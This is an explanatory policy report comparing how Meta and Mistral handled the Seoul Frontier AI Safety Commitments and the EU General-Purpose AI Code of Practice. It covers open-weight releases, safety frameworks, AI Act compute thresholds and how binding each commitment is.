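# How Meta and Mistral responded to the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

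## The two commitments, the two companies and what each did

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) are voluntary documents that AI companies sign to show how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments at a summit in May 2024. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 to help companies show that they comply with part of the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI.

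Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, and Mistral AI, a start-up in Paris, were then the best-known Western developers of AI models that anyone can download. Both signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish a safety framework before a further summit in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. Meta published one in time, but Mistral did not. In July 2025, Mistral signed the EU Code, while Meta refused to.

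### Open-weight models

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training produces. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Many leading companies keep this file private and let customers use the model through an app or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Users of Meta's earlier models could also modify them and train them further, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Companies and journalists often call such models "open source", although their licences may contain restrictions that open-source software does not allow.

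Open release makes a safety promise harder to keep, because most ways of correcting a mistake depend on holding the only copy of the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close an abuser's account, tighten its filters or take the model offline. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this to their copies. Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 to researchers only, but on 3 March someone leaked the weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta could not recall them. According to VentureBeat, the leak set off a worldwide movement of people running models on ordinary hardware.

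Safeguards are also weaker in an open model. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they usually add separate software that screens inputs and outputs. That software is not part of the weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave it out. The weights do include the trained refusals, but a user who can train the model further can remove them. According to Meta's documentation for an open model of October 2026, which Lambert (2026) quotes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Meta gave that version extra safety training because people would run it "without system guardrails". Meta also recommends that they add guardrails of their own, but private users are not obliged to do so.

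For an open-weight developer, then, nearly everything depends on the decision to release. This matters in particular for the Seoul Commitments, which rest on risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a company must add safeguards or stop. A company that finds its closed model has crossed a threshold can withdraw it, but published weights cannot be recalled. Meta nonetheless argues for openness on safety grounds too, describing open release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) as "part of how safety work advances across the field".

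### How the Seoul Commitments arose

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and hosted a follow-up with South Korea, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government's opening-day announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists sixteen signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the large American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu from China, and Mistral, the only signatory from the European Union.

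Companies that had no safety framework were to publish one before the AI Action Summit in France in early 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would measure risks and at what point it would consider a severe risk intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model below that point, the company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The announcement quoted representatives of thirteen of the sixteen signatories, but none from Mistral, Naver or Samsung. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, praised Llama 3, the open model Meta had released a month earlier, and called for "continued streamlining of international initiatives". He did not mention thresholds or halting development. Such quotations are weak evidence of what a company intends. Naver, for example, was not quoted in May but later published a framework. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio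 welcomed the commitments in the same announcement but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

On Friday 7 February 2025, the British government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). This brought the total to twenty. The Paris summit opened the following Monday, so the four companies had only a weekend to meet the deadline.

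### How the EU Code of Practice arose

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Code is tied to a law, the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The Act puts obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. It puts additional obligations on providers of the most capable of these models, which it classes as having systemic risk. The Code sets out practical steps a company can take to meet both sets of obligations.

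The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, universities and policymaking to lead the drafting of the Code, and they worked for about nine months, according to the chairs' statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, on an AI Act website run by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. One working group covered transparency and copyright, and three others covered the assessment of systemic risk, technical measures against it and governance measures. The experts published successive drafts and revised them in response to comments. After one round of comments, they refined individual measures but kept the Code's objectives, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

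The final Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. A company that declines to sign is still subject to the AI Act and must demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

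The Act exempts models released under a genuinely open-source licence from part of the documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, so a developer cannot avoid the heavier obligations by publishing the weights of a very capable model.

### Meta

Meta has its headquarters in Menlo Park, California, and about three billion people use its apps. It makes its money from advertising, and for most of its history as an AI developer it did not need to sell access to its models. It has far greater resources than Mistral. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a training-data supplier, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Three months later, investors valued the whole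 of Mistral at about the same amount as Meta had paid for that stake.

After the 2023 leak, Meta made openness its policy. Llama 2, released in July 2023, had a licence that let most organisations use it commercially. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. In July 2024, two months after Seoul, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which VentureBeat ranks level with the best closed systems of the time. By early 2026, users had downloaded Llama models 1.2 billion times. Reviewers disliked Llama 4, released in April 2025, and Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions to raise the model's benchmark scores.

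The next model was closed. Meta introduced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as the engine of its own assistant and offered outsiders only a private preview through an API. Kahn noted that this made it even less accessible than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said that it hoped to open later versions, and it has since done so for two models:

- Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026, a model of 30 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer. It was Meta's first open release in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).
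- Muse Spark Open, on 15 October 2026, with 816 billion parameters. Its licence is restrictive: companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, and everyone must accept a policy on permitted uses.

Meta still releases open weights, but no longer for its best models. Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with added safety training. By the time it came out, Meta had already released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3, whose weights it had not decided to publish in September. A few days before Muse Spark Open, Meta had also unveiled its closed frontier models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's leading models were open when it signed at Seoul and when it refused the Code fourteen months later. It turned to closed models nine months after the refusal.

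### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* dates its first hire to June 2023 and its hundredth to 30 September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit. The company therefore had a staff of fewer than a hundred when it signed the same Seoul Commitments as Google and Microsoft.

The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led an investment in September 2025 that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. A year later, Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung, also a Seoul signatory, led the second round. One of the co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). The Commission also regulates Mistral through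 its AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models. However, the fund invested more than a year after Mistral signed the Code, so its investment cannot by itself explain the signature.

Mistral sells to companies and governments, including HSBC, Airbus and the French Ministry of Defence. It offers them models they can run on their own machines, without depending on an American supplier. Mensch told a French National Assembly hearing in May 2026 that scanning the French military's source code with an American model would create an "irreparable dependency", according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). The article also describes Mistral as smaller than its American rivals in adoption and revenue.

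Mistral has always released some models openly and offered others only through its own services. It previewed its latest flagship, Mistral Large 4, through an API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, two weeks after Meta released Muse Spark Open. The model has about one trillion parameters. Its licence is free for most users but not for those who sell hosting of the model, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a German report on the release. Both companies therefore released very large open-weight models with limits on commercial use in October 2026, but only Mistral's was its developer's most capable model.

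### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February–March 2023 | Meta releases Llama to researchers, and the weights leak |
| April 2023 | Mensch, Lample and Lacroix found Mistral |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies, including Meta and Mistral, agree to the Seoul Commitments |
| July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B with open weights |
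| Early February 2025 | Meta publishes its safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework |
| 7 February 2025 | Four more companies join the Seoul Commitments |
| 10 February 2025 | The Paris summit opens; Mistral has published no framework |
| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 with open weights |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| July 2025 | Mistral backs the Code; Meta refuses to sign |
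| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models take effect |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta introduces Muse Spark as a closed model |
| 2 August 2026 | Date set for the start of the Commission's enforcement powers |
| 10 August 2026 | Meta releases Muse Glimmer with open weights |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark Open |
| 29 October 2026 | Mistral publishes the weights of Mistral Large 4 |

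In March 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, included Meta's safety framework among the twelve that it knew of. In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still included Mistral among six Seoul signatories that had not published one. The European Commission lists Mistral as a signatory of the full Code but does not list Meta.

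| | Safety framework promised at Seoul | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Published | Refused |
| Mistral | Not published | Signed |

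## What the two texts required

Mistral had promised to publish a safety framework and did not. Meta had never promised to sign the Code and was not legally required to. How much each company avoided by its choice depends on the wording of the two documents and, for the EU rules, on whether its models are large enough to face the most demanding obligations.

### The Seoul Commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the pledge in a public archive of AI policy documents, is about two pages long. The signatories agree to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, in line with eight numbered paragraphs. Before the next summit, in France, each must show how it has done so by publishing a framework for handling severe risks.

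Paragraphs I to V of the Seoul commitments cover risk management. Paragraph I commits a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company should consider what the model can do, how people might misuse it and how well the safeguards work. Paragraph II commits the company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to monitor how close its models come to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and take input from trusted actors such as its home government. Paragraph III commits it to describe how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights.

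Paragraph IV commits a company to set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. The company may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. Paragraph V adds a general promise to keep investing in risk assessment and safeguards.

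The other three paragraphs cover accountability and openness. Under paragraph VI, companies adhere to the first five paragraphs and assign staff and resources to the work. Under paragraph VII, they tell the public how they are implementing the pledge, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. They should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models, their framework and their adherence to it, so a company could comply by stating that no outsider is involved.

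The pledge also lists current best practices, including red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it), rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. It sets no dates for these practices.

Each company chooses the thresholds that trigger its promise to halt, so a company that sets them very high can keep the promise without ever stopping a model. If it publishes no thresholds, outsiders cannot show that it has crossed one. The published framework therefore matters more than any other item in the pledge. Without it, outsiders also have no procedure to hold the company to and cannot check whether it has complied with most of the other paragraphs.

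The Seoul commitments offer two possible excuses for a signatory that did not publish a framework. One is a clause that lets companies' approaches evolve because the science is still developing. This clause allows a company to rewrite its framework, but it is a weak excuse for never having had one. It applies to how a company meets the eight paragraphs, and the promise to publish is in the introduction. A company that changes its approach must also explain why in a public update.

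The definition of frontier AI is a better excuse. The pledge covers only general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, that definition fits the models of only a few companies at a time. A developer somewhat behind them could argue that it had no frontier model and so nothing to put in a framework. Mistral, which had fewer than a hundred employees when it signed, could have made this argument more easily than Google or OpenAI.

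The argument that the pledge does not apply to a company without a frontier model is still not very good. The promise to publish has no exception for companies that have yet to build one, and a framework is supposed to set thresholds before a model reaches them. The UK government also presented the sixteen signatories as the most significant AI technology companies in the world. A firm that accepted that description in May 2024 could hardly claim a few months later that the pledge had never applied to it. However, nobody is responsible under the text for deciding which models qualify, so no one could have officially rejected that claim.

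### The three chapters of the Code

The Code is much longer, and most of what a signatory produces under it goes to a regulator. Under the transparency chapter, providers document each model on a standard form, as the European Commission explains. The copyright chapter requires providers to collect only lawfully accessible web data, obey machine-readable signals such as robots.txt (a file listing what automated visitors to a website may collect) and avoid sites flagged for infringement. They must also limit infringing output and give copyright holders a contact point for complaints, according to the Future of Life Institute.

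The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter's ten commitments in full. The main duties span a model's lifecycle.

Like the Seoul commitments, the Code requires each signatory to write a safety framework, but it prescribes much more of the content. The framework must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when the company expects to have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. At least once a year, the company must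 reassess the framework and check whether it has followed it.

Before releasing a model, the signatory must assess four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The company must also look for other systemic risks and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. Its own staff must test the model, and so must qualified outside evaluators. Outside testing is not required if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none.

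Under the Code, a company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that people defeat. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This is close to the Seoul promise to halt. Both documents let the company decide how much risk is too much, but the Code limits how it does so. The company's tiers for the four risks must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one tier must be one the current model has not reached. The company must also justify the whole scheme to the AI Office.

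The company must put its justification for going ahead with the model in a Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model reaches the market. The report also covers how the model works, the test results, and the safeguards and their limits, and it must state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it delivers an interim version. It must normally send an update every six months for its most capable models.

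After release, the signatory must report serious incidents involving its model. The deadlines run from the day it becomes aware of the model's involvement:

| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

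A final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

This chapter is particularly difficult for open-weight developers. It lists recall as one response to an unacceptable risk, but they cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. The safeguards must withstand attacks such as further training that strips out refusals, and the company must consider its release strategy when choosing them. One safeguard the chapter gives as an example is keeping the weights private at first and widening access in stages. A company that follows these rules in good faith has to judge an open model by how people will use it after removing the safeguards.

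The chapter's security duties, which mainly protect model weights from theft, are lighter for open developers. They end when the company publishes the weights, and they do not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download.

The Code also lets small companies put less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. Mistral has probably outgrown part of this relief. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise stops at 250 employees, and Mistral's science team alone had grown to roughly 300 people by October 2026, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). However, the Code extends the relief to somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

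The Code requires less public disclosure than the Seoul pledge. Signatories must publish a summary of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The full documents go to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential. Mistral could therefore comply with the Code without publishing the framework it had promised at Seoul. A signatory that has not published a framework may still have one.

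### What a signature changes in law

The legal duties come from the AI Act and are the same whether or not a company signs the Code of Practice. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give usable information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

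Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and securing the model against digital and physical attack.

Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it meets these duties. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to prove compliance. Signatories can therefore point to their adherence, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Other companies must persuade the Commission with a method of their own. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means". Meta signed none of the Code, so it must do this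 for all its duties.

Signatories to the Code have an accepted way to comply with the Act, but the AI Office can still find that a particular company has broken the law. CSET goes further and calls the protection a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act. The Commission's more cautious wording seems right, since the Act itself uses that phrase for harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request.

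A company that does not sign the Code still has to do most of the work. Meta does not have to use the Code's forms, tiers or reporting schedule, but it must evaluate its most capable models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect unreleased weights. Refusing to sign left Meta free to argue that less demanding methods are enough, at the risk that the Commission would disagree.

### The open-source exemption

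Both companies might have hoped to avoid some of these duties by publishing their weights, because Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from two of its four requirements. These providers do not have to supply technical documentation to the authorities or information to businesses that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content.

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Many open-weight models do not meet this condition. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open AI models are. That licence meets the condition, but those of Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large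 4 are hard to reconcile with it because both restrict some commercial users.

The exemption does not apply to any model with systemic risk, whatever its licence. This makes sense because misuse of the most capable models could do the most harm, and letting anyone inspect a model does not prevent misuse. The case for exempting open models is that formal documentation adds less when anyone can inspect them.

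### The compute threshold

For a large open-weight developer, then, the important question is whether its model counts as having systemic risk. The Act's category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is difficult to measure, the Act also presumes that a model belongs in the category if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the Commission, but may argue that the presumption is wrong for its model.

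Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

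Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. Meta could have stayed below it only by stopping training at about 4 trillion tokens. The model was a year old when the Code appeared, and the rules become enforceable later for existing models than for new ones, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* notes. But Meta had already built a model above the threshold and could expect its next flagship to exceed it too, so the safety chapter could realistically have applied to Meta when it refused the Code.

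### Is any Mistral model above the line?

The answer is less clear for Mistral. Its recent large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any one token, and the formula counts only those. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, according to Mistral (2025). Large 4 has about a trillion, of which 49 billion are active. An older model, Mistral Large 2 from July 2024, has 123 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token.

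| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4 trillion |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 14 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion | 41 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 34 trillion |

A model's total size can therefore be a poor guide to whether it reaches the threshold. Large 4 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but Mistral could train it on eight times as much text before reaching the threshold. Large 2 would have reached it with slightly less text than Meta used for Llama 3.1, so Mistral may already have had a model above the threshold when it signed the Code.

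The European Open Source AI Index found no information on the data used to pretrain Large 3, so one of the formula's inputs is missing. The hardware allows a rougher estimate. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, a good rate for a large training run, they would have needed more than three months to reach 10^25 FLOP. Without knowing how long the run lasted, one cannot tell whether Large 3 reached that threshold.

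Large 4 is more likely to have crossed the threshold. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, though Mistral gives the number as 3,800. Each chip can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Running 3,800 of them at full speed for 60 days would deliver about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so they would cross the threshold if they averaged about a fifth of their maximum speed. Large runs usually average more than that, although mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips less efficiently.

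Further training before release also counts towards the total. After the preview, Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. All this makes it more likely than not that Large 4 is above the threshold. The main reason for doubt is that being above it would imply more than twice as much training text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

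In its legal documentation, Mistral classifies Large 3 and Medium 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5 each as a "General Purpose AI Model". If Mistral believed these models carried systemic risk, one would expect it to say so there. But the label does not rule out systemic risk, because a model with systemic risk is also a general-purpose model, and the classification is only Mistral's own view.

Mistral could also accept that a model was above 10^25 FLOP and still contest the presumption. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, and they warned that the fixed threshold might soon capture hundreds of models, most of them well behind the frontier. They wanted the Commission to update the figure and give companies a quick way to challenge it.

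But Mistral's advertising would weaken such a challenge. The company describes Large 4 as one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity and says it ranks in the top five on an independent index of how well models find and fix security flaws. Attackers also benefit from finding and reproducing flaws, and every signatory of the safety chapter must assess four risks, including large-scale cyberattacks.

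Signing in July 2025 may therefore have added little to Mistral's obligations at the time. If none of its models was above the threshold, it took on the paperwork in the two general chapters, which the Act required in some form anyway, and accepted the safety chapter for models it had yet to build. Meta would have had to apply the safety chapter to its flagship models from the start.

### Five tests of a binding commitment

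A commitment is binding in law if an authority can enforce it, and binding in practice if a company keeps it because breaking it would have consequences. Five features help show how binding a text is in either sense: a definite duty, a deadline, someone who checks compliance, a penalty, and consequences for leaving.

| Test | Seoul Commitments | The Code, with the AI Act behind it |
|---|---|---|
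| Definite duty | Publish a safety framework; most of the content is up to the company | Produce a framework, Model Reports and incident reports with prescribed content |
| Deadline | The Paris summit of February 2025 | Dates tied to each release and each incident |
| Someone who checks | Nobody appointed | The AI Office |
| Penalty | None | None for breaking the Code as such; fines for breaking the Act |
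| Cost of leaving | Reputation only | Loss of the accepted route to compliance; the legal duties remain |

The Seoul pledge does better on the first two tests than its voluntary status might suggest. Many of its clauses are soft, with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "should consider", but it is easy to check whether a company has a published framework on the day of the summit. The framework's quality is harder to judge, since a thin document would also meet the deadline.

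Nobody was officially responsible for checking, though. The update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, records its publication and the addition of new signatories in February 2025, but not which signatories had delivered a framework. Outside groups such as METR did the checking, which was possible only because the pledge required publication. Under the Code, by contrast, the AI Office can read everything and ask for more, while the public may see only a summary or nothing.

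The Code relies on the penalties in the Act, under which the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company would not be fined merely for missing one of the Code's deadlines, but it could no longer claim to have followed the Code and would have to show in some other way that it had met the underlying legal duty. If it could not, it would be liable. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine.

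A signatory can stop complying with the Seoul pledge without notice or any formal procedure, at the risk of criticism. A company that left the Code would still have to meet the obligations in Article 53 of the EU AI Act and, for its most capable models, Article 55. It would be in the same position as Meta has been since July 2025, bound by the law but without an agreed way to show that it complies.

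## Which signatories published a safety framework by the Paris deadline

Meta published its safety framework a week before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Mistral had not published one by then and does not appear to have done so since.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) is dated 3 February 2025, about eight and a half months after the Seoul summit. Meta wrote in the introduction that the document was in line with the Seoul Commitments and gave the same reason when announcing the release on its website.

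### METR's list

In December 2025, METR, a non-profit evaluator that keeps a public list of safety frameworks, counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that fell short. IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI, without a policy on severe risks, and Samsung had written a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

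METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) compares the twelve frameworks on nine components, including risk thresholds, conditions for halting development and a timetable for testing. The last column of the table shows how many of these components METR found in each framework.

| Signatory | Document | Published | Components found (of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 9 |
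| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 9 |
| Magic (signed February 2025) | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | 7 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | 5 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | 8 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Probably February 2025 | 9 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | 3 |
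| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Probably February 2025 | 9 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | 8 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft in February 2025, final version later | 5 |
| Nvidia (signed February 2025) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | 3 |
| IBM | Summary of existing governance practices | Not counted by METR | – |
| Samsung | On-device AI Safety Framework | Not counted by METR | – |
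| Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | – | – |
| 01.AI, MiniMax (signed February 2025) | None | – | – |

The total depends slightly on how IBM and Samsung are counted. In March 2025, METR mentioned their papers in a footnote as similar documents written in response to the pledge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter and counts eight signatories that failed to honour the commitment. Mistral failed to do so on either count.

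### On time, late and in draft

Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in the month of the Seoul summit, so all three had little left to do before the Paris deadline. Three days before the Paris meeting, OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments, pointing to its existing framework and promising a revised version later in the year.

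The other thirteen original signatories had to write a framework, and twelve of them apparently had not published one by the start of 2025. Only four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The fourth was Magic, a developer of coding models that had not yet signed the pledge. The exception among the thirteen seems to be Naver, whose framework is dated 2024 in the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

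On the day Meta released its document, the commentator Zach Stein-Perlman predicted in *Meta Frontier AI Framework* that several more companies would publish theirs within the week to appear to meet the deadline. He seems to have been right. METR's list appears to be in order of publication, with G42, Cohere and Microsoft between Meta and Amazon, and the file name of Amazon's framework suggests it was finalized on 9 February. If that order is correct, five companies published in the last week before the deadline, and ten of the twenty signatories were on time.

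This rush is good evidence that the pledge changed what companies did, because five firms writing frameworks purely for their own reasons would be unlikely to finish in the same week. Work on the EU Code may have given them another reason to prepare a framework, but the Code was still five months from completion.

The pressure to publish seems to have gone after the deadline. METR counted the same twelve published frameworks in March and December 2025, and none from the other eight signatories.

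The least clear case is xAI, which published only a draft in February. Çelebi (2025) writes in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that xAI released the draft at that month's summit. But the file name of the copy METR linked to in March is dated 20 February, ten days after the summit opened. Either the draft was late or xAI replaced an earlier version. The company then gave itself until 10 May to finish and missed that date as well, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. By December, METR was listing the framework without the word "draft".

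Nvidia was probably late too, since its document comes after xAI's on METR's list. But it signed only on 7 February and was at most a few weeks late.

### Mistral's missed deadline

Mistral does not appear to have set a new deadline or publicly explained why it missed the original one. It does not even seem to have argued that it had no frontier model.

Lack of staff would be a weak excuse for not publishing a framework, because a modest document would have been enough to get onto METR's list. Cohere's framework is listed with three of the nine components. METR also offers an example text, "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", which a company somewhat behind the leaders could adapt. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks.

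Mistral may since have sent the AI Office a confidential framework under the Code, but that would not fulfil its promise to publish one.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

No government appears to have published an assessment of who had kept the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, assessed the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and announced the results on 19 February 2025.

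The group checked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. It also gave each a letter grade for the quality of its policy as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. Ten of the sixteen failed at least one component, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that the tracker found six companies had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part and six had fallen short. The six that fell short are probably the six with an F. Six of the original signatories also have no framework on METR's list: Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, IBM and Samsung. If these are the same companies, Meta was one of the four that complied in part.

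The Midas Project graded harshly. Six companies had met every component of their commitments, but none of them got more than a B-. It found risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades are one campaigning group's opinion, and a more lenient reader could have marked the same documents higher. The finding that Mistral had published nothing doesn't depend on that kind of judgement.

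Publishing a safety framework was only one part of the pledge, so Meta could publish on time and still not fulfill it. The Midas Project did not say in its announcement which part Meta had missed, but other readers identified some likely candidates.

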